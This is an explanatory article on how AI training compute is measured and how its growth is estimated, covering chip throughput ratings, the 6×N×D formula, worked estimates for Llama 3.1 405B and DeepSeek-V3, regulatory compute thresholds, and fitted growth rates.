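# Measuring the growth of AI training compute across chip generations, and its relation to spending

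## What training compute is and what can be counted

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into producing an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most current models are neural networks, which use very large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as the next word. The weights start out close to random. In training, a program passes a batch of examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers, works out how to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. Developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, repeat this with new batches over trillions of words. Almost all of the calculation is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers.

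Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large or small values. The number of operations needed to run a given dataset through a given network is roughly the same on any machine. The number of chips or days depends on the hardware, and the cost depends on both the hardware and the market. According to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the number of operations depends on the network's architecture and number of weights, the volume of data, how often developers reuse the data, and the training algorithm. They describe training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. However, running finished models, known as inference, uses the majority of all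 AI compute because models produce so many answers, even though each answer takes far less computation than a training run.

### Totals and speeds

A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and inconsistent industry spelling adds to the confusion. The chip designer NVIDIA writes "teraFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second, while Google Cloud's chip specification page *TPU7x (Ironwood)* uses "TFLOPs" for the same unit.

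A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, set thresholds for both total operations and operations per second. As Sastry and colleagues describe it, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The total a cluster performs depends on the hardware's speed and on how long and how well someone uses it. A cluster exactly at the second threshold would reach the first in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, at full speed, and in 29 days at 40% of full speed. In a year at full speed, it would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations.

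### How to read a chip's rating

Developers train large models on accelerators, which are processors built to do many simple calculations in parallel. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images. Researchers adopted them for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Google's equivalent is the tensor processing unit (TPU). NVIDIA's accelerators contain circuits called Tensor Cores, which, according to NVIDIA, multiply and add small matrices in a single instruction. Chips that share a design form a generation, and NVIDIA's recent generations are Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin.

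An accelerator's speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. The standard 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, 8 for range and 23 for precision. The 16-bit format BF16 keeps the 8 bits for range but has only 7 for precision, while the older FP16, also 16-bit, has 5 for range and 10 for precision (ALCF, 2021). Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second. Hopper added an 8-bit floating-point format and Blackwell a 4-bit one.

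Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's rated speed. But going from 16-bit to 8-bit floating-point numbers more than quadruples the rating of NVIDIA's Rubin chip, and does not change it on Google's TPU v6e. The label "8-bit" can also be ambiguous, because it can refer to floating-point numbers or integers. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes notes on supercomputing hardware, lists the Blackwell Ultra chip at 5,000 trillion operations per second for 8-bit floating-point numbers and 165 trillion for 8-bit integers.

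A second source of confusion is sparsity. If half the values in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern, recent NVIDIA chips can skip them and run up to twice as fast. Specification sheets often list this doubled "sparse" figure. NVIDIA lists the H100, its main Hopper chip, at 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers. The rate without sparsity is half that, according to *H100*, the University of Tübingen's guide for users of its cluster. This "dense" figure of 1,979 trillion is also the sparse figure for 16-bit numbers, so without a label it could be either. For Rubin, NVIDIA states training speeds as dense and gives a sparse figure only for inference.

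All figures in the table are dense and in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). NVIDIA's comparison of the two Blackwell chips omits 16-bit speeds, so the Blackwell Ultra figure comes from Lockwood. The B200 figure is half the chip's 8-bit rate, based on the ratio Lockwood lists for a lower-power version.

| Chip (generation) | Year | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Maximum power | Source |
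|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 312 | 624 (integer only) | 1,248 (integer only) | 80 GB | 400 W | NVIDIA, NVIDIA |
| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 GB | 700 W | NVIDIA |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 192 GB | 1,200 W | NVIDIA |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 GB | 1,400 W | NVIDIA, Lockwood |
| Rubin GPU (Rubin) | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | not listed | NVIDIA |
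| TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 192 GB | not published | Google Cloud |

Google does not disclose Ironwood's power draw, according to the chip-industry site XPU.pub. For Rubin, NVIDIA gives only a figure for a whole site, 40,000 chips in a 100-megawatt facility, which works out to 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the facility's other power use.

How much faster a new chip generation is depends on the number formats being compared. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell Ultra as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but that figure compares 4-bit operations on the new chip with 8-bit operations on the old one. When both chips use the same format, the gain is about 2.5 times. insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025) reports Google's claim of a tenfold gain for Ironwood over the earlier TPU v5p. The v5p has the same rating for 8-bit floating-point numbers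 as for 16-bit ones, so the tenfold figure includes a gain from the shorter format that only Ironwood offers. At 16 bits the gain is fivefold. Both companies' arithmetic is correct, and a developer who moves to the shorter format may get much of the benefit. But a growth series that changes format partway through combines gains from faster chips with gains from shorter number formats.

All these ratings are peak throughput, the most a chip could do if its circuits never waited. NVIDIA calculates the A100's peak at the chip's boost clock, a raised running speed. In a real run, processors wait for data from memory or other chips, and sometimes for repairs. Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a training run achieves. Memory strongly affects utilisation, but throughput ratings don't account for it. For example, NVIDIA's H200 has the same peak throughput as the H100 but 141 GB of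 memory instead of 80 GB.

### A run, a data centre, a fleet and the world

"AI compute" can refer to at least four different objects, and the figures for them are not interchangeable.

One measure of training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a single training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains public databases on AI, estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

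A data centre's computing capacity is measured as a speed. The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning the peak throughput of 1.5 million H100 chips. At peak 8-bit speed, the site could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two days, or in five at 40% utilisation. A data centre's size limits how fast a run can go there, but it is poor evidence of how large any run has been. The record for a single site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's reckoning. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

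A company's fleet is hard to count because the company that owns the chips is not always the one that uses them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's holdings at roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which also serves outside customers. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million and rented most of them. SpaceXAI has agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 site to Anthropic, a rival developer. A table of owners would list that site under SpaceXAI and a table of users would list it under Anthropic, so adding entries from both would count it twice.

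The last object to count is the world's supply of AI compute. By the same estimate, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running at that date if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. One figure for "the world's AI compute at the end of 2025" can therefore be two thirds higher than another without either being wrong, because one counts chips sold and the other counts chips running.

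### Stock and flow

The world's total AI chip capacity is a stock, everything in existence at a given moment, while the capacity that chip designers sell in a quarter or a year is a flow. The two grow at the same rate only when the flow has grown at a steady rate for a long time, which has not happened with AI chips. According to Epoch AI, new capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

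After a slowdown of this kind, the stock keeps growing faster than annual additions for some years, because the old stock is small relative to the new additions. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and that the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the capacity added in 2024. Combined with the total of 20 million, these ratios imply that the stock was 1.7 million at the end of 2023 and 6.7 million at the end of 2024, with additions of 4.9 million in 2024 and 13.3 million in 2025. On these rounded figures, the stock grew 3.9-fold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. If additions then grew 2.5-fold each year, the stock would grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, gradually approaching the growth rate of additions.

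Epoch AI's headline finding on the current trend is that *new* global computing capacity doubles every nine months. Omitting "new" turns this into a claim about total capacity and understates how fast that total has been growing.

A training run's total compute is computing speed multiplied by time, so it can grow without new hardware if developers let the run go on longer. Epoch AI attributes the growth of training compute to longer runs as well as to more and better chips.

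### Converting growth rates

Writers express the same growth in three ways: as a factor per year, as a doubling time, or in orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, then

- doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*
- orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.699), or a doubling every 5.2 months (12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ 5). A doubling time of *m* months corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 2^(12 ÷ *m*).

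| Quantity, from Epoch AI's estimates | Factor per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of leading language-model training runs | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | 0.52 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Power of the largest data centre | 2.3× | 10 months | 0.36 |

Doubling times can make two growth rates look closer than they are. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles every 6 months, and compute that grows fivefold a year doubles every 5.2 months, a difference of less than four weeks. Over five years, however, fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and fivefold growth by more than 3,000. Percentages can also be misread, since a fivefold rise is an increase of 400%, not 500%.

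### Three kinds of index

An index tracks one quantity over time, and three kinds are used for AI hardware. A hardware volume index counts chips, each as one unit. A performance-weighted index also counts chips, but weights each one in proportion to its throughput or some other measure of performance. A monetary index measures an amount of money, such as the purchase price of the chips, their rental value or the cost of a training run.

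The number of chips shipped and their total computing power grow at different rates when the mix of chips changes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments doubled over the same period because a larger share of the chips were of a more powerful type. Planning factory output requires the growth in chip numbers, while estimating how much training the chips could support requires the growth in computing power. Neither figure shows what Google paid, which depends on the price of each type.

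Weighting chips by performance also involves choosing which use of the chips to measure. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two Google chips of the same generation. The TPU 8t, for large-scale training, has a peak of 12,600 TFLOP/s at 4 bits. The TPU 8i, for serving users, reaches 10,100 TFLOP/s but has a third more memory and moves data in and out of it about a third faster. The 8t therefore counts for a quarter more than the 8i when chips are weighted by peak throughput, but for less than the 8i when they are weighted by memory.

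## Estimating the compute of one training run

Any figure for the growth of training compute depends on estimates for single training runs. Researchers either count the operations that the model's design and data require, or multiply the chips' running time by the speed at which they worked. Meta's technical report on Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek's on DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, give enough detail to show both methods. Neither model is near the frontier today, but the same arithmetic applies to newer models.

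### Counting operations from the model

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a token passes through the network, almost every weight, also called a parameter, is used in one multiplication and one addition. The forward pass, which turns input into output, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

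The backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights, costs twice as much. At each layer of the network the computer needs to know how the error depends on that layer's weights. It also needs to know how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can carry the correction back to the layer before. Each of these takes a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one. Two operations forward and four backward make six, which gives the standard formula:

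C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If developers freeze some weights, so that training doesn't update them, each frozen weight requires 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

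The formula omits attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, so the omission matters most for small models and long texts. *DAiSy* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, gives a full count of 8.55 × 10^8 FLOP per token for a small model with 123.5 million weights in its matrix multiplications, which is 15% more than six times the number of weights. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), attention adds 29% for a model of about 8 billion parameters that reads 8,192 tokens at a time. Part of that 29% comes from a convention of counting comparisons with later tokens, which the model never uses. For Llama 3.1 405B, the gap is only about 7%.

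A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so N must be the number of active parameters, those that a single token uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the US developer Reflection AI describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. The model was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text). The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of 21.

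### Counting operations from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak throughput × utilisation

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one A100 running for a week at its 16-bit peak would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. Utilisation falls below 100% partly because some calculations have to finish before others can start. Failures about every three hours during the training of Llama 3 lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

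The hardware method covers all the computation the chips did, whatever the training technique, so it cannot separate one use from another. If a cluster trains one model and generates data for a second, the chip-hours alone do not show how much compute went to each.

A published utilisation figure also depends on the operation-counting method. To calculate utilisation, developers measure how many tokens each chip processes per second, multiply by the operations per token, and divide by the chip's peak operations per second. A hardware estimate that uses the developer's utilisation figure therefore checks the running time and the token count, but not the operations per token.

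### Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a dense model, in which every token uses all 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's stated total. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes attention and a final training stage on texts of up to 131,000 tokens.

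Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips, each sustaining about 400 TFLOP/s, or 41% of the 16-bit peak. Dividing the total compute by the chips' combined speed gives 67 days, or 26 million chip-hours. Another stage ran on 8,192 chips at 430 TFLOP/s each, and the whole run would have taken 125 days at that pace. The true duration should lie between these two figures, plus any time lost to interruptions. This fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for leading models. This is only a plausibility check, because the calculation starts from the total it is meant to test.

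### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a follow-up paper from DeepSeek, gives a figure of about 250 billion operations per token, higher than the formula's 222 billion. Using this figure raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

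The developer also published the running time for this run. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with regulations. The follow-up paper gives a speed of 385 TFLOP/s per chip. The product of this speed and the chip-seconds is again 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
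|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| 6 × N × D | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| More detailed count | 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Pre-training chip-hours | about 26 million (inferred) | 2.664 million |
| Main number format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Speed per chip | 400 TFLOP/s | 385 TFLOP/s |
| Utilisation, 16-bit peak | 41% | 39% |

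DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in an 8-bit format, yet it states utilisation against the 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s. Measured against the 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, utilisation falls by half. The total stays the same:

- 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 38.9% = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP
- 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds × 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 19.5% = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Combining the 8-bit peak with the 39% figure wrongly doubles the estimate to 7.4 × 10^24, because DeepSeek's utilisation figure is relative to the 16-bit peak. Erben and colleagues advise using the peak for the number format of the training run, which is sound only if the utilisation figure refers to the same peak. Developers still report utilisation as DeepSeek did. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* states the utilisation of 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak, and explains that the figure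 measures effective training speed, not how busy the 4-bit circuits are. On a B200, whose 4-bit peak is four times its 16-bit peak, combining such a figure with the 4-bit peak would inflate an estimate fourfold.

DeepSeek also gives a second, higher utilisation figure for the same run, 43.7%, or 432 TFLOP/s. This figure counts comparisons between all pairs of tokens, including the half that the model never uses. It raises the hardware estimate to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Estimates for this unusually well documented run therefore range from 3.3 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a spread of about a quarter, even with no error in the data.

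### What belongs in the total

These totals cover pre-training. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever led to success. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took 5,000 of the total 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%, and extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000. Leaving out both would lower the total by about 4%.

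Reinforcement learning runs have since become much larger. Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind estimate that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's later R1-Zero model used one fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. For Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection used 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks. If all the chips ran throughout, they could have performed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at their 16-bit peak. At just over 5% utilisation, this stage would have used as much compute as Beam's pre-training, and at 11% the two stages together would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

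The simple formula does not work well for this stage. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and developers may train on only some of the generated text. Generation can still account for most of the compute. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took 10^11. An estimate based only on the training updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

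Their study proposes a general test for what to count. Computation belongs in the total if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. By this test:

| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's own attempts | Yes |
| Running a larger "teacher" model to guide the final model's training (distillation) | Yes |
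| Training the teacher | No |
| Generating synthetic data that other models could reuse | No |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | No |

The reasoning is that reusable data is like any other dataset, and that experiments add more to a developer's general knowledge than to one model. Developers may also skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it.

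Published figures may not show how much compute went into work outside the final training run. The chip-hours reported for DeepSeek-V3 leave out earlier research and test runs, as well as the compute used to train the R1-series model that helped teach it to reason. Meta's report describes small trial runs that helped the company choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The largest of these used 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.03% of the final run's compute, but that figure does not cover Meta's other research.

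### How legal thresholds count compute

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training starts. Providers can meet that deadline by applying the formula to the planned number of parameters and tokens.

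The law refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities to include. This conflicts with the table above, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Their study advises the Commission and does not represent its position.

They also recommend that providers report both a model-based and a hardware-based estimate and average the two. They specify a geometric mean in the main text and a harmonic mean in the annex, but the results differ by less than 2% for a typical gap between the methods.

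California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations. California's law counts both integer and floating-point operations, from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but does not list synthetic data. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold and below the American one. DeepSeek-V3 is below both on any of the estimates above. Whether Beam exceeds the EU threshold could depend on the utilisation of its chips during reinforcement learning.

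Epoch AI and its co-writers object that rules of this kind overlook much of the compute that makes current models capable. They give three main examples:

- **Distillation.** DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Counting only the student's training hides most of the work.
- **Synthetic data.** Generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took the equivalent of about 25% of its pre-training compute. The writers call this an extreme case.
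- **Reward models.** These separate models score the attempts in reinforcement learning. Developers may generate millions of answers to train them.

They add that a unit of compute does not contribute equally at every stage, since reinforcement learning can improve reasoning far more per operation than further pre-training. Epoch AI's own estimates, which add up pre-training and post-training compute, also exclude synthetic data generation.

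There is still a good case for a simple rule, because a developer can estimate training compute before a run, an auditor can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable across companies. A wider count would also need a way to divide a teacher model's compute among all the models that learned from it, and Erben and colleagues know of no reliable method. A threshold only has to identify models that deserve closer examination, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

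Heim and Koessler preferred an even simpler rule that counted only pre-training. They argued that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that developers repeat it too often to keep measuring it. This was reasonable in 2024 but no longer is. As Beam shows, a rule limited to pre-training could miss most of the compute used to train a current model. It is now better to count reinforcement learning in full and to report the compute used for teacher models and synthetic data separately.

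There is less agreement on where to set the threshold. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure captures many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), reports that Anthropic once supported 10^26 as a starting point but has proposed 10^25 since June 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss highly capable models.

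### When a developer discloses nothing

Most leading developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to estimate it. They usually start with whatever is public about the developer's chips and assume typical values for the rest.

OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how the uncertainty builds up. It reportedly trained on about 25,000 A100 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s. Suppose the run lasted between 60 and 120 days, at a utilisation between 20% and 60%. The lowest combination gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the highest gives 4.9 × 10^25, six times as much. The geometric mean of the two is 2 × 10^25, which could be too high or too low by a factor of about 2.4. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies inside the range. Any error in the reported number of chips would change these estimates in proportion.

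Outsiders can also guess the number of active parameters (N) and training tokens (D) and calculate compute as 6 × N × D. An error in either guess changes the estimate by the same factor. Agreement between the two methods supports the estimate only if the guesses come from separate evidence.

A third approach infers compute from performance. An analyst compares a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known, and assumes that similar scores took similar compute. If one developer has better training methods than the others, this approach will overestimate the compute it used. Anthropic says that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models.

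The best evidence on accuracy comes from models whose developers published enough to apply both methods. Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 such models in Epoch AI's database and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The error is at least this large for secret runs, where the inputs themselves are guesses. Beam's developer reports utilisation of only 18–21% on B300 chips, so an outsider who knew the exact chip-hours but assumed a typical 40% would have estimated about twice the true compute.

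For a threshold set in powers of ten, a twofold error in a compute estimate matters only if the run is near the threshold, but it matters more for a growth rate. When compute grows fivefold a year, a run estimated at twice its true size appears about five months ahead of the trend. An error that affects every run equally would leave the growth rate unchanged. But if an analyst mistakenly starts doubling the estimates when developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training, the measured growth rate will be too high.

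## Fitting a growth rate to many training runs

Analysts calculate a growth rate by plotting each model's estimated training compute against its release date and fitting a line. Published rates range from about twofold to more than elevenfold a year. Much of that spread comes from which models and years the analysts included.

### From a list of models to a slope

The analyst first decides which models to include. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) draws on a database of "notable" models, which are highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically significant. For its headline growth rate, Epoch AI uses only language models that were among the top five by training compute when they were released. An analyst could also include only models that used more training compute than every earlier one, or track a single company's largest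 models.

Each rule suits a different question. Notable models show how the field's prominent projects are growing, and the top five show what the leading developers are doing. The running record shows the most compute anyone has used in a training run, but it can never fall, so a slowdown appears only as a long gap between points. One company's models mostly reflect that company's strategy.

The fitted growth rate also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI's 2025 study counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Listing every variant separately would add many points with nearly equal compute and flatten the fitted line.

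The next step is to take logarithms and fit a straight line by least squares:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *t* is the release date in years, and *b* is the slope in orders of magnitude per year. The yearly growth factor is 10^*b*. Without logarithms, the fit would depend almost entirely on the newest models, because the largest runs of 2025 used more than a thousand times as much compute as the largest runs of 2020.

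The analyst can then test for a break, a date at which the slope changed. To do this, they fit separate lines before and after the date and check whether these reduce the errors by more than the extra flexibility would on its own. If they try every possible date and keep the best one, they will often find a break in pure noise, so a date chosen that way has to pass a stricter test.

The last step is to estimate an uncertainty interval for the growth rate. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws a random sample of the same size from the list of models, allowing repeats, and refits the line. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 90% of the slopes form a 90% interval. Epoch AI gives an interval of fourfold to sixfold for its current rate of fivefold a year.

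### Nine models, six growth rates

Even a small, hand-picked list shows how much the first decision matters. For seven of these nine models, the compute is six times parameters times tokens, using the developers' published numbers. GPT-4's figure is the midpoint of the range from the previous section, and Grok 4's is Epoch AI's estimate. The last column ranks each model against the earlier ones on the list.

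| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters, tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Rank at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion, 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2021 | 280 billion, 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1 |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 540 billion, 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1 |
| LLaMA 65B | Meta | Feb 2023 | 65 billion, 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 2 |
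| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | not published | 2 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | Jul 2023 | 70 billion, 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Jul 2024 | 405 billion, 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Dec 2024 | 37 billion active, 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Jul 2025 | not published | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

Fitting the line to different parts of this list gives the following rates. The intervals come from the standard regression formula, which is quicker than a bootstrap and assumes random scatter around the line.

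| Models included | Number | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 3.1× | 1.5–6.5× |
| Two largest at release | 7 | 4.2× | 2.2–8.2× |
| Running record | 6 | 4.3× | 2.8–6.6× |
| Running record from December 2021 | 5 | 5.4× | 2.9–10× |
| Running record from March 2023 | 3 | 3.8× | too few models |
| Meta's models | 3 | 23× | too few models |

Including every model reduces the growth rate because Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were far from the largest of their time, lower the later part of the line. Using the two largest instead of the running record hardly changes the rate.

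The start date affects the growth rate as much as the selection rule does. Compute rose only 1.6-fold in the 19 months between GPT-3 and Gopher, so leaving out GPT-3 makes the line steeper. A line that starts with GPT-4 is flatter, because GPT-4 was a large jump in compute. The list has so few models that the intervals overlap heavily, so it can't establish that one rule's growth rate really differs from another's.

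Meta's 23-fold growth rate is calculated correctly, but it describes a company catching up. Its compute per run grew 70-fold in 17 months. If Meta had continued at that rate, it would have trained a model with 2 × 10^28 FLOP by July 2026, forty times the compute used to train Grok 4.

### Published growth rates since 2018

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, made the first widely cited estimate of the growth rate of training compute in *AI and Compute* (2018). They selected well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The compute used in these results grew 300,000-fold over that period, doubling every 3.4 months, which is equivalent to growing 11.5-fold a year.

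Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems, going back to the 1950s, for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They treated the unusually large models that began to appear in late 2015 as a separate group. Compute in that group started at a high level but doubled only about every ten months, more slowly than in the rest of the field.

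Sevilla later directed Epoch AI, which has updated the figure several times. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports that a May 2024 study found growth of four to five times a year since 2010. The 2025 study of compute thresholds used 4.6 times a year, and the November 2026 dashboard gives five times a year for language models since 2020. Stanford's 2025 AI Index gives a doubling time of about five months for notable models of all kinds, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026).

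| Estimate | Models | Period | Factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | selected large runs | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | milestone models | from 2010 | 4× | 6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | unusually large models | from late 2015 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | frontier models | from 2010 | 4–5× | 5.2–6 months |
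| Epoch AI, 2026 | top-five language models | from 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The first estimate was much steeper mainly because of its start and end dates. AlexNet took under a week to train on two consumer graphics cards. Over the next five years, researchers made a one-time jump in scale by learning to spread a run across hundreds or thousands of chips.

AlphaGo Zero, at the other end, was exceptional for its time. OpenAI estimated that it used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3, released two and a half years later, used only about twice as much. Measuring from AlexNet to GPT-3 instead of to AlphaGo Zero gives growth of just under sixfold a year. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, someone would have trained a model with as much compute as Grok 4 in early 2021, more than four years before xAI did.

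The later estimates agree more closely, but they are not independent. They come from largely the same group and successive versions of the same database, so an error in how that group estimates the compute used in secret runs would affect them all.

The dashboard's data may end about a year before its November 2026 update. Epoch AI puts the total growth among top-five models since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. At fivefold a year, growth from the start of 2020 would reach that total in 5.7 years, in autumn 2025. By November 2026 it would have reached about 60,000-fold. The 10,000 figure may simply be loosely rounded, but the November 2026 update is not evidence that compute grew fivefold during 2026.

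### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

In the hardware formula, total training compute grows by the product of the growth factors for chip count, running time, peak speed and utilisation. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which shows how much each factor contributed. Heffernan cites Epoch AI's breakdown of this growth for frontier models since 2018.
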